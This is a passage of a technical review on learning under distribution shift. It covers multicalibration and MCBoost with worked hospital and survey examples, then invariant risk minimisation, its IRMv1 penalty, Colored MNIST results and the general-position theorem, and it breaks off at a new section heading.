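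This bound holds for every σ in Σ, including the one that fits the target best. It limits the error itself, so it also implies the comparison with reweighting, whose error can't be negative.

The proof depends on the target only through w, and training doesn't require knowing w. One predictor therefore works for every target whose density ratio is close to some function in H. If the density ratio is far from every function in H, the bound is loose, but so is the bound for reweighting with the same class of models.

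The proof doesn't group cases by prediction, so it doesn't need full multicalibration. Full multicalibration gives a stronger result. If w is in H, it makes the average of w · (Y − v) zero among source cases with prediction v. By the same identity, target cases with prediction v have an average outcome of v, so the predictor is still calibrated in the target.

### How MCBoost builds the predictor

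MCBoost is the algorithm that Kim and colleagues use to make a predictor multiaccurate or multicalibrated. It starts from any predictor and some labelled source data, and repeats two steps:

1. Audit: fit a simple regression that tries to predict the remaining error Y − f(X) from X. If the predictor is biased under some weighting h, the regression should find a function like h.
2. Correct: add a small multiple of that function to f.

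The algorithm stops when the audit finds no violation larger than α. To get multicalibration as well, it sorts cases into ranges of predicted values and audits each range separately.

In the two-hospital example, the initial prediction is 0.14 for everyone, and H contains only the constant function 1 and the density ratio for B, which is 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones. Each correction below is just large enough to remove the violation found in the audit.

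| Step | Younger | Older | Average at A | Average at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Correct with the density ratio | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Correct with the constant | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Correct with the density ratio | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Correct with the constant | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| True rates | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

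Each pair of corrections halves the remaining errors, so the predictions approach the true rates. The algorithm uses only outcomes from A. After the first correction, the average at B is right but the predictions for both age groups are wrong, so a correct average does not guarantee good individual predictions.

The loop must end because every correction reduces the squared error. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives the calculation. If the average of h · (Y − f) is a, the best correction adds a/E[h²] times h to the predictor and lowers the average squared error by a²/E[h²]. In the first correction above, a is 0.08 and E[h²] is 2, so the squared error falls by 0.0032. The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so if every violation is larger than α and E[h²] is at most 1, there can be at most 1/α² corrections.

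### Two tests on survey data

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on two US household surveys linked to death records. The source was NHANES, a health and nutrition survey with 20,050 adults, and the target was NHIS, a health interview survey with 19,738. They used inputs such as age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and general health to estimate the share of people who died within 15 years. People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of the NHANES sample but only 6.8% of NHIS, and the death rate was 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS.

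The predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. MCBoost then corrected it, auditing with ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients). The table gives the estimated death rate minus the true one, in percentage points.

| Group | True rate (%) | NHANES average | Reweighting | Random forest | Random forest with MCBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
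| Age 18 to 24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

Most of the improvement over the NHANES average came from the random forest. MCBoost halved the remaining error, and reduced the error in 11 of the 12 subgroups, all except people aged 75 and over. The corrected forest had a smaller error than reweighting in 9 of the 12 subgroups. It had a smaller error in 7 when compared with a stronger version of reweighting that used a separate propensity model for each subgroup.

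For people aged 18 to 24, reweighting was almost exact and much better than the corrected forest, which put their death rate at 4.0% instead of 2.2%. Using the NHANES average for that age group would have been more accurate than the corrected forest. A random forest trained on reweighted records had the lowest overall error, 0.35 points, but this method needs data from the target. The difference between 0.35 and 0.52 means little, because chance variation in a death rate measured on about 20,000 people is around 0.3 points.

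This was also a favourable test, because covariate shift is about as plausible here as it ever is. Both surveys cover the US population in the late 1980s and early 1990s and differ largely in how heavily they sample each group, so there is little reason for the death rate of people with the same age, health and habits to differ between them.

The second test used more extreme shifts. The outcome was whether a person voted in the 2014 midterm election. The source was 31,319 online interviews with volunteers, and the reference was 20,000 responses from higher-quality surveys, all from the Pew Research Center. The researchers fitted a propensity model between the two samples and raised its odds to a power q to create artificial targets. With q = 3, for example, odds of 2 become 8 and odds of one half become one eighth. They used three kinds of propensity model: a logistic regression, a logistic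 regression with interactions between pairs of inputs, and a decision tree.

The error of the plain source average grew steadily with q. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied a lot, especially under the logistic shifts. Capping the extreme weights reduced the variation but increased the error at large q. MCBoost with ridge audits had low error under all three kinds of shift and varied less than reweighting. MCBoost with decision-tree audits did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable error under both logistic shifts.

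In terms of the bound, the tree audits failed because they covered no function close enough to the density ratio. A small tree sorts people into a few groups and treats everyone in a group alike, whereas logistic odds depend on every input. Ridge regression doesn't match logistic odds exactly either, since those are exponentials of linear functions, but it evidently came close enough. An analyst who reweights can look at the target before choosing a propensity model, but a developer who wants one predictor for all targets has to choose the audit functions before seeing any of them.

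### From average outcomes to individual predictions

A hospital that wants to know which patients to call after discharge needs good predictions for individuals. Under covariate shift, the best predictor E[Y | X] is the same in every population, so a developer who had learned it exactly could use it for any target population. But no method learns it exactly from limited data, as Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) point out in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*.

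Whether multicalibration helps with this depends on H. Globus-Harris and colleagues give an example where it doesn't help. If H consists of randomly chosen subsets of the population, even a great many of them, then a predictor that returns the overall average for everyone is approximately multicalibrated, because each subset has about the same average outcome as the whole population.

They prove that every predictor that is multicalibrated for H is optimal, in the sense of having the lowest possible squared error, exactly when H meets a weak learning condition. Take any set of cases on which the best predictor E[Y | X] has a lower squared error than the best single number. The condition is that some function in H also has a lower squared error than that number on the set, if only slightly. (H must also be closed under rescaling and adding constants, which is true of linear functions and regression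 trees.)

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose f is multicalibrated but not optimal. Then there is a value v such that E[Y | X] does better than f on the cases where f predicts v. Since f is constant on those cases, the weak learning condition implies that some h in H also does better there. Such an h must be correlated with the error Y − v on those cases, which contradicts multicalibration. Conversely, if the condition fails on some set, a predictor can return the average outcome for everyone in the set and be multicalibrated without being optimal.

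This result concerns a single distribution. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend it to targets under covariate shift. They make two main assumptions about H. The weak learning condition, with a margin γ, must hold in every target as well as in the source. H must also contain the product of any of its functions with the density ratio of any target. The theorem says that if f takes m different values and its squared multicalibration error on the source is at most γ⁶/(256m²), then in every target

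risk of f ≤ lowest possible risk + 3γ

The second assumption is needed because multicalibration for h in the target is multicalibration for w · h in the source. The assumption makes H large, since applying it repeatedly adds w² · h, w³ · h and so on.

The theorem requires far more precision than any real dataset can provide. With γ = 0.01 and ten different predictions, the squared multicalibration error must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and measuring an average that precisely would take about 10¹⁵ cases. With γ = 0.1 the guarantee is uninformative, because it allows an excess squared error of 0.3, while predicting 0.5 for everyone never gives a squared error above 0.25. The theorem describes the limit of perfect multicalibration, but a developer can't use it to estimate how well a particular predictor will do.

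### Treatment effects and survival times

The argument for averages applies to other quantities with little change. Kern and colleagues apply it to the effect of a treatment on patients with inputs x, defined as the difference between their expected outcomes with and without the treatment. A simple way to estimate this effect is to fit one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtract their predictions. This involves two covariate shifts even with a single target, because treated and untreated patients differ from each other as well as from the target population. If both models are multiaccurate for the relevant density ratios, both have small errors in the target, and so does their difference.

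Kern and colleagues also use the method to combine observational and randomised trial data. A large observational study can give biased estimates because doctors choose whom to treat, while a randomised trial avoids this bias but is often small. They train a model on the observational data, then audit and correct it on the trial data, which takes fewer cases than training a model from scratch. This approach reduced errors under covariate shift in simulations and in a partly simulated study based on the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme with both kinds of data. Methods designed specifically for treatment effects use the data more efficiently when there is no shift, and Kern and colleagues do not propose to replace them.

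*Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) applies MCBoost to survival times, which are often incomplete because a study ends or a patient leaves before the event happens. MCBoost needs an outcome for every patient, so Ye and Li estimate the survival rate with and without patient i and use the difference to calculate a substitute outcome for that patient. With complete data, the substitute for "survived past time t" is 1 or 0. MCBoost then runs on the substitutes as usual.

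They report results competitive with reweighting, both in simulations and in a cardiovascular risk study of two large cohorts. However, their assumptions are stronger than covariate shift. Given X, the source and target must share a distribution of dropout times as well as survival times, and dropout must be unrelated to survival, at least within broad groups of patients. These assumptions could fail if one hospital loses track of its sickest patients.

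### Which functions the audits cover, and when to stop

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) studies what MCBoost converges to. The algorithm keeps adding audit functions together, so its predictor ends up multiaccurate for sums of those functions as well as for each one. If the audits fit linear functions of a fixed set of inputs, this adds nothing, because a sum of linear functions is linear. But sums of small decision trees can approximate almost any function. Given enough data and enough rounds, tree audits should therefore handle logistic shifts too, so their failure in the voting study was probably due to limited data and early stopping.

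The guarantee is also weaker for some targets than for others. Any nonnegative function h in the class defines a target with density ratio h(x)/E_source[h(X)], and the error in that target's average is at most α/E_source[h(X)]. This bound is about 7α for a target consisting only of people aged 18 to 24, who were 14% of the NHANES sample, and 100α for a group that makes up 1% of the source.

In simulations, Ye and Li found that a random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger average error within demographic groups, so checking overall accuracy cannot replace an audit. They also found that auditing more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error. Kim and colleagues' claim that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy holds with unlimited data, because the best predictor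 is multicalibrated and every correction lowers the squared error. With limited data, however, some of the patterns found in audits are noise, and correcting for them makes predictions worse. Stopping early helps, and choosing the stopping point by cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the data) worked well throughout.

The 2026 paper also extends universal adaptability to several source populations by pooling the data and using a separate density ratio for each source. It still assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in every source, so the method does not use the differences between sources that invariant risk minimisation relies on.

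### A bound without the covariate shift assumption

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, uses multiaccuracy without assuming covariate shift. The outcome is one of two labels, and the learner has unlabelled data from the target, so this is domain adaptation and not target-independent learning. A standard bound for a classifier f, relative to a class G of other classifiers, is

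target error of f ≤ training error of f + λ + discrepancy

Here λ is the smallest sum of training error and target error that any single classifier in G achieves. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training inputs to target inputs, in how often f disagrees with a classifier in G.

Stavropoulos shows that the training error can be dropped from the bound if f satisfies a condition called shift multiaccuracy. For every g in G, f must disagree with g on the target inputs no more often than the training labels disagree with g, up to a small ε. Let g* be the classifier that achieves λ. When f is wrong on a target case, either g* is also wrong or f and g* disagree. The first happens at most as often as g* is wrong in the target, and the second at most as often as g* is wrong in training, plus ε. The target error of f is therefore at most λ + ε.

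Suppose the training and target populations are identical and the best classifier in G is wrong 10% of the time. Then λ is 20%, and the bound on the error of f falls from 30% to 20%. Ordinary multiaccuracy on the training data gives the same improvement. When the populations differ, its bound also includes the discrepancy between them.

A learner can check shift multiaccuracy without target labels, because it involves only training labels and target inputs. The term λ is large if the relation between inputs and labels changes so much that no classifier in G suits both populations, but the learner cannot estimate λ without target labels.

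### What happens when P(Y | X) changes

The proof for average outcomes fails at a specific step. It turned the error in the target into a weighted error in the source, which is only valid if E[Y | X] is the same in both. Without that assumption, the error has two parts:

E_target[ Y − f(X) ] = E_target[ E_source(Y | X) − f(X) ] + E_target[ E_target(Y | X) − E_source(Y | X) ]

The first part is the error we would have under covariate shift, so it is still at most α + Δ(σ). The second part is the average change in the relation between inputs and outcome. We cannot bound this change using source data or unlabelled target records, as in the example of the older patients who returned more often at hospital B.

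For example, suppose two groups each make up half of both populations. Their average outcomes are 0.2 and 0.6 in the source, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the target. A predictor that returns 0.2 and 0.6 is perfectly multicalibrated on the source for every function of X. It estimates the target's average as 0.4, but the true average is 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the second part of the error, 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6).

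Reweighting also gives 0.4, since the groups are the same size in both populations and every weight is 1. The predictor is therefore still universally adaptable, but this only means that it does no worse than reweighting, which is also wrong here. If the first group's average in the target could be anything from 0 to 1, the true overall average could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 with the same source data.

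The changes can also cancel out. If both groups averaged 0.4 in the target, the estimate of 0.4 would be correct even though the predictions for both groups were wrong.

The bound on individual predictions fails for a related reason. As Wu and colleagues note, it requires one predictor to be optimal in every target, but here the best prediction for the first group is 0.2 in one population and 0.4 in the other. Adding more functions of X to H can't help, because the predictor already passes every audit based on functions of X. Wu and colleagues' extension uses grouping functions that depend on both X and Y.

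Pooling the source with a second source in which the first group averages 0.4 would hide the change. On an equal mix of the two, the predictor that returns 0.3 for the first group is perfectly multicalibrated but wrong in both populations.

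## The invariant risk minimisation objective

The relation between inputs and outcome can differ between data sources, and pooling the data can hide this. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources separate and searches for a representation Φ of the inputs that has the same relation to the outcome in every source. It then predicts from Φ alone.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into two steps. The representation Φ turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is w∘Φ, meaning "first Φ, then w". (Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even when the outcome is a number such as blood pressure.) By their definition, Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w has the lowest possible risk on top of Φ in all of them:

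Rᵉ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rᵉ(w′∘Φ), for every classifier w′ and every environment e

For squared loss and cross-entropy, this is the same as requiring that E[Y | Φ(X)] be equal across environments. Take squared loss first, and consider the cases in environment e where Φ(X) = h. The classifier has to give all of them the same prediction w(h), and their average loss is

(w(h) − Eᵉ[Y | Φ(X) = h])² + the variance of Y among these cases

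The variance does not depend on w, so the best w(h) is the conditional expectation. Some classifier is therefore best in both of two environments if and only if their conditional expectations are equal at every h that occurs in both. That classifier can return the common value at each shared h and, at any other h, the conditional expectation from the one environment where h occurs.

With cross-entropy, w(h) is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that Y = 1. If Y = 1 in a share q of cases, the best logit is log(q/(1 − q)). Different shares have different best logits, so the same argument applies. A share of exactly 0 or 1 is an exception because the best logit would be infinite. Kamath and colleagues handle this case by requiring only that, for any ε above zero, some classifier come within ε of the lowest risk in every environment.

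Because the definition applies only to shared values of h, it can hold trivially. A Φ that passes photographs through unchanged, pasture included, counts as invariant because hardly any photograph occurs in two environments. Restricting w helps. A linear w, for example, has to use the same weights on all cases, so we can check whether it suits two environments that have no photograph in common. Arjovsky and colleagues add in their closing dialogue that a simple rule that fits every training environment may also hold for inputs that none of them contains.

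### The constrained problem

A representation that discards everything can be invariant, so the objective also has to reward accuracy. IRM is the following problem:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summed over the training environments

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every training environment e

Kamath and colleagues solve this exactly for the two-clue problem at the start of the report, where shape is right 75% of the time and background 90% or 80%. Each clue has two values, so there are four possible inputs, which Φ can group in 15 ways. Only three satisfy the constraint: grouping by shape, putting all inputs together, and grouping by whether the two clues agree. The last two give no information about the label, so grouping by shape has the lowest risk and IRM selects it.

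With images, we can't list the possible groupings, and the constraint is awkward for gradient-based training because it contains its own optimisation. To check one candidate Φ, we have to find the best classifier on top of it in each environment, and we have to do this again after every small change to Φ. This is called a bi-level problem. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that merely deciding whether two environments have a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even for linear relationships. A fast method therefore has to use an approximation or make extra assumptions about the data.

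### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues settle for an approximation, IRMv1, which they reach in five steps. The first is to replace the constraint with a penalty:

Σ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

Here D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e, and λ sets the weight of D relative to the risk. For gradient descent to work, D has to change smoothly with Φ and w.

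The second step is to choose D. Suppose w is linear and the loss is squared error. The best classifier in environment e then has a formula:

wᵉ = Eᵉ[Φ(X) Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ Eᵉ[Φ(X) Y]

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and wᵉ, but it is discontinuous at the invariant solution in the earlier three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let Φ consist of X₁ and c · X₂, where c scales X₂, and let w = (1, 0), which predicts from X₁ alone. The invariant solution is c = 0. When c is 0.01, the best classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight of about 91, so the distance is very large. When c is exactly 0, the second feature is always zero, a weight on it has no effect, and the distance is zero.

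An alternative is to avoid inverting the matrix. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, which state that its errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The new penalty is the squared amount by which w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖ Eᵉ[Φ(X) Φ(X)ᵀ] w − Eᵉ[Φ(X) Y] ‖²

In the example, this comes to c²σ⁴. The table compares the two penalties for σ² = 10.

| c | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
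|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the distance penalty, gradient descent would push c away from the invariant solution, towards representations dominated by X₂, and heavily regularising the regression does not fix this. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero for large c. With these numbers it levels off at 0.83, though the limit is close to zero for small σ². The second penalty falls smoothly to zero at the invariant solution.

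The third step fixes w at some non-zero value and trains only Φ. If we trained both, training could shrink the penalty towards zero without changing the predictor. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction and the risk unchanged, but it shrinks the violation of the normal equations by a factor of 100, and its square by a factor of 10,000. This is possible because we can apply any invertible transformation to Φ and undo it in w. For the same reason, fixing w doesn't restrict which predictors we can learn, because we can adjust Φ to compensate.

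The fourth step is to reduce w to a single number. Fixing w at (1, 0, …, 0) would mean that only the first feature affects the prediction, which looks like a severe restriction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors it is none. Write v for the vector of weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs. Some Φ and some linear w that is best in every environment produce v exactly when

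v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0, for every environment e

This condition means that scaling all the predictions up or down by a common factor doesn't reduce the risk in any environment. One direction of the proof is easy because no multiple of w can do better than w if w is the best linear classifier on Φ. For the other direction, let Φ output the prediction as its only feature, and let w be the number 1. Kamath and colleagues show that the same equivalence holds when Φ is nonlinear. From here on, Φ is the whole predictor and w = 1 is a dummy used only to test it.

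In the three-variable example, this condition is enough to find the right answer. If the predictor puts weight a on X₁ and b on X₂, the condition is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

The condition holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. That leaves two predictors, (a, b) = (0, 0) and (a, b) = (1, 0), and the second has the lower risk. With more inputs, each environment's condition describes an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoids can intersect in several separate pieces, one of which contains the predictor that always returns zero. The problem is therefore not convex, and the result of training can depend on its starting point.

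The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For squared loss, the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, taken at w = 1, is

2 · Eᵉ[ (Φ(X) − Y) · Φ(X) ]

This is twice the violation of the single remaining normal equation. The derivative makes sense for any differentiable convex loss, and it is zero exactly when w = 1 is the best multiplier. With cross-entropy, for example, it is Eᵉ[(p − Y) · Φ(X)], where Φ(X) is the logit and p the corresponding probability. This gives the final objective:

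IRMv1: minimise Σ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [ d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 ]² } over Φ

If Φ has several outputs, the dummy w multiplies all of them.

### Estimating the penalty and choosing λ

Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data, and squaring the derivative estimated from one batch overstates the penalty on average. Suppose the true derivative is zero and the batch estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their squares average 0.01, so a perfectly invariant predictor still receives a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two independent batches from the same environment. Because the errors are independent, the product equals the true squared derivative on average, although a single product can be negative.

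At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM with every environment weighted equally. As λ grows, its solutions slowly approach those of the constrained problem with a linear w. In the three-variable example, suppose the predictor is X₁ + b · X₂, where b is a small weight on X₂, the effect of Y. The derivative in the penalty is 2(2σ² + 1)b², so the penalty is proportional to b⁴. The reduction in risk from using X₂ is roughly proportional to b, which is much larger than b⁴ when b is small, so b is never zero at any finite λ. When λ is already large, increasing it 1,000-fold shrinks b only about 10-fold.

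Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same fourth-order behaviour in small networks. Some other invariance penalties contain a second-order term and remove a spurious feature completely at a finite strength, whereas the IRMv1 penalty only shrinks it. Wang, He and Cui also find that under IRMv1, reliance on a feature can fall and then rise again as λ increases, with sharp drops at large values.

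Sampling noise limits how large λ can be. Kamath and colleagues take three training environments in which shape is right 75% of the time, then shift the percentages by up to half a point to imitate this noise. With the exact percentages, the version of IRM with a scalar w learns to predict from shape. With the shifted ones, its only solution is the predictor that returns zero for every input. IRMv1 behaves almost identically in both cases while λ is small, but as λ grows it switches abruptly to the zero predictor in the noisy environments. A developer therefore needs a λ large enough to suppress the background and small enough to tolerate noise. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

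The timing of the penalty also matters. In the image experiment described below, λ reached its full value of about 91,257 only after 190 of 501 rounds of training, according to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reuses these settings. The delay lets the network learn useful features before the penalty dominates. But *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) plots the IRMv1 objective for the two-clue problem and finds that it often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one, so gradient descent can get stuck partway.

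### What a linear classifier can miss

The original definition sets a condition for every value of Φ(X), whereas IRMv1 sets only one per environment. That condition is on an average over all cases, so errors at different values of Φ(X) can cancel out.

Suppose a predictor returns 0.2 for half of the cases and 0.4 for the other half. In one environment, these predictions equal the average outcomes in the two halves. In another, the average outcomes are 0.4 and 0.3. The squared-loss condition sums the errors, each weighted by the prediction, which in the second environment gives 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments, even though each prediction corresponds to a different average outcome in each. In multicalibration terms, IRMv1 penalises violations of multiaccuracy in each environment, with the predictor itself as the only grouping function.

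Arjovsky and colleagues knew of the gap. Their example is a representation that returns zero for every input. It passes the invariance test because all linear classifiers are equally good on it, even where the average outcome isn't zero and zero is a bad prediction. They expected the risk term to eliminate such cases, since lowering the risk tends to make w = 1 the best of all classifiers, not just the linear ones. They left open whether the two terms together eliminate every non-invariant predictor, and how to build a penalty for nonlinear w. Kamath and colleagues later showed that a non-invariant predictor can remain, and that IRMv1 may then do worse than ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues also had no proof that a modest number of environments is enough when Φ is nonlinear.

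### The synthetic regressions

The first experiment in the IRM paper enlarges the three-variable example. There are ten inputs that cause Y and ten that Y causes, and the training data consist of 1,000 samples from three environments with different noise levels. Three choices give eight versions of the task:

- The noise that changes between environments is either the noise in Y or the noise in its effects.
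- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influences causes, outcome and effects or is absent.
- The learner sees either the inputs themselves or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix has mixed causes with effects.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRMv1 with ERM and with invariant causal prediction, the subset-testing procedure of Peters and colleagues. They measured how close each method's weights were to the true values on the causes and to zero on the effects. IRMv1 had the most accurate weights overall in every version of the experiment, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, so its errors were small on the effects and large on the causes.

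The comparison with ERM is informative, because both methods had the same data and ERM relied on the effects of Y. The comparison with invariant causal prediction is less informative, because only one of the eight versions of the experiment meets that procedure's assumptions about noise and hidden variables and also leaves the inputs unscrambled. Scrambling matters because the procedure can only choose among the inputs as given. The experiment does show that, in linear problems with few inputs, IRMv1 can handle conditions that the older method excludes.

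### Colored MNIST

The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became the standard demonstration of IRM. It is the image version of the two-clue problem, with the shape of a handwritten digit as one clue and its colour as the other. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from the MNIST digits as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Even a perfect reader of digits is now right only 75% of the time.
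3. Choose a colour code by flipping the final label with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The label noise in the second step is essential because without it, ERM could learn to rely on shape given enough data, as in the cow example.

They trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

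| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The greyscale network receives no colour information, so its accuracy shows what this kind of network can achieve from shape alone. IRMv1 came within about six points of that accuracy, even though no one had specified that colour was the problem. A predictor that ignored colour completely would be equally accurate in all environments, apart from chance, but IRMv1 lost about four points at test time, so it still used colour to some extent. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the logit, the curves for the three environments nearly coincided in the middle and diverged at extreme values. They suspected that there were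 too few images at the extremes to estimate the differences. The slow, fourth-order shrinking of spurious features may also have contributed.

A bigger reservation concerns how they chose the settings. They tried random hyperparameters for IRMv1, according to Kamath and colleagues, and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over the training and test environments together, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. *Fishr* reports that they ran 50 trials. The 66.9% therefore shows that good settings exist, but a developer without target data could not have found them this way. Kamath and colleagues reran the task 100 times with random settings and squared loss, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the test environment. But the network they picked by its training objective, as a developer would have to, did notably worse there than predicting zero for every image.

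Colored MNIST also can't distinguish IRM from some rival methods. The mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every environment, so a method that matches the distribution of features given the label could solve the task equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained a linear layer on a fixed language encoder, so that ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same parameters. The tasks were to judge whether a book review is helpful, to sort news articles by topic and to tell thrillers from romances by their plots. In each task they created a misleading clue in three ways: the label produced the clue, a hidden variable influenced both, or the selection of examples made the two correlate. For instance, a planted word agreed with the label in 70% of cases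 in one training environment, in 90% in the other and never in the test environment.

IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations when the clue was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it gave up a clue that works there. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment gave that the penalty can work in a linear model. However, the researchers had still arranged the environments so that the clue varied and the real signal did not. With clues that had some real meaning, such as the names of actors, the result depended on careful tuning of λ.

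### Invariance as a principle of induction

Arjovsky and colleagues also argue for IRM on philosophical grounds. Scientists often make progress by finding variables in which different phenomena obey the same law, which gives them reason to expect the law to hold more widely. If a falling apple and the planets follow the same equations, gravitation is probably real. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, extends this argument to truth in general. A false statement becomes probable if a body of text repeats it often enough, so high probability under one distribution is poor evidence of truth. Agreement between independent sources is better evidence, and the philosopher Robert Nozick even defined objective facts as those that stay the same under all admissible transformations. In this account, environments are the transformations, and IRM looks for a Φ such that Y is independent of the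 environment given Φ(X). Once we know Φ(X), learning which environment a case came from doesn't help us predict its outcome. (This form assumes cross-entropy loss and an unrestricted w.) Lopez-Paz's book *The Invariance Principle* summarises the idea as "frame your problem so its answer matches across circumstances". One objection is that a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment and not need this principle. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep appearing. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited", and attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and the small amount of information in a single label. The argument is a reason to value agreement between environments, but it doesn't determine which environments to compare. Nozick thought that people discover the relevant transformations only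 gradually, together with the facts, whereas IRM requires them before training starts.

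## Which training environments are needed

A developer can check invariance only across the training environments, but needs it to hold in environments that nobody has sampled. Whether it holds there depends on how the training environments differ. If they are random halves of one dataset, every representation passes the check, because both halves come from the same distribution. If they differ only in image background, the check cannot show that lighting is also unreliable.

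### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues answer the question for linear problems. In their model, some variables Z₁ have a stable relation to the outcome and other variables Z₂ do not:

Y = γ · Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ can correlate with both Z₁ and ε, in a different way in each environment. The learner receives only d inputs X, which are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, but some linear function of X recovers Z₁. The ideal predictor recovers Z₁ and applies γ, so it is linear in X, with weights v*. In the three-variable example, Z₁ is the cause X₁, Z₂ is the effect X₂, and v* is (1, 0).

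Now take a predictor whose weights differ from v* by a vector u. Its error is u · X − ε. Multiplying the error by each input and averaging gives one number per input:

cᵉ(u) = Eᵉ[X Xᵀ] u − Eᵉ[X ε]

The training environments are in general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every u other than zero,

dimension of the space spanned by the vectors cᵉ(u) > d − r

In words, the errors of any wrong predictor must relate to the inputs in sufficiently different ways in different environments.

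The theorem concerns a representation Φ of rank r, which keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If one classifier on Φ is best in every training environment, and these environments are in general position of degree r, then the same classifier is best in every environment that fits the model. This is because the errors of the best linear classifier are uncorrelated with the features it uses, so Φ must map every vector cᵉ(u) to zero. A linear map of rank r sends only a space of d − r dimensions to zero, but for any non-zero u the vectors span more than d − r dimensions. So u is zero, and the predictor is the ideal one.

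With 20 inputs, as in the synthetic regressions of the IRM paper, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 12 environments and one of rank 1 needs more than 39. Higher-rank representations keep more information, so they leave fewer directions in which an error can go undetected and need fewer environments. If there are enough environments and they vary freely, the dimension condition holds with probability one.

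Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and IRMv1 did well in those regressions with only three environments. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-variable example violates it however many values σ² takes. The predictor that always returns zero has error −Y, and the covariances of X₁ and X₂ with Y are σ² and 2σ². Their ratio is the same in every environment, so the covariance vectors span only one dimension, and the theorem requires two. The zero predictor therefore met the invariance condition in that example, and adding environments would not have excluded it.

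### Counting the unstable features

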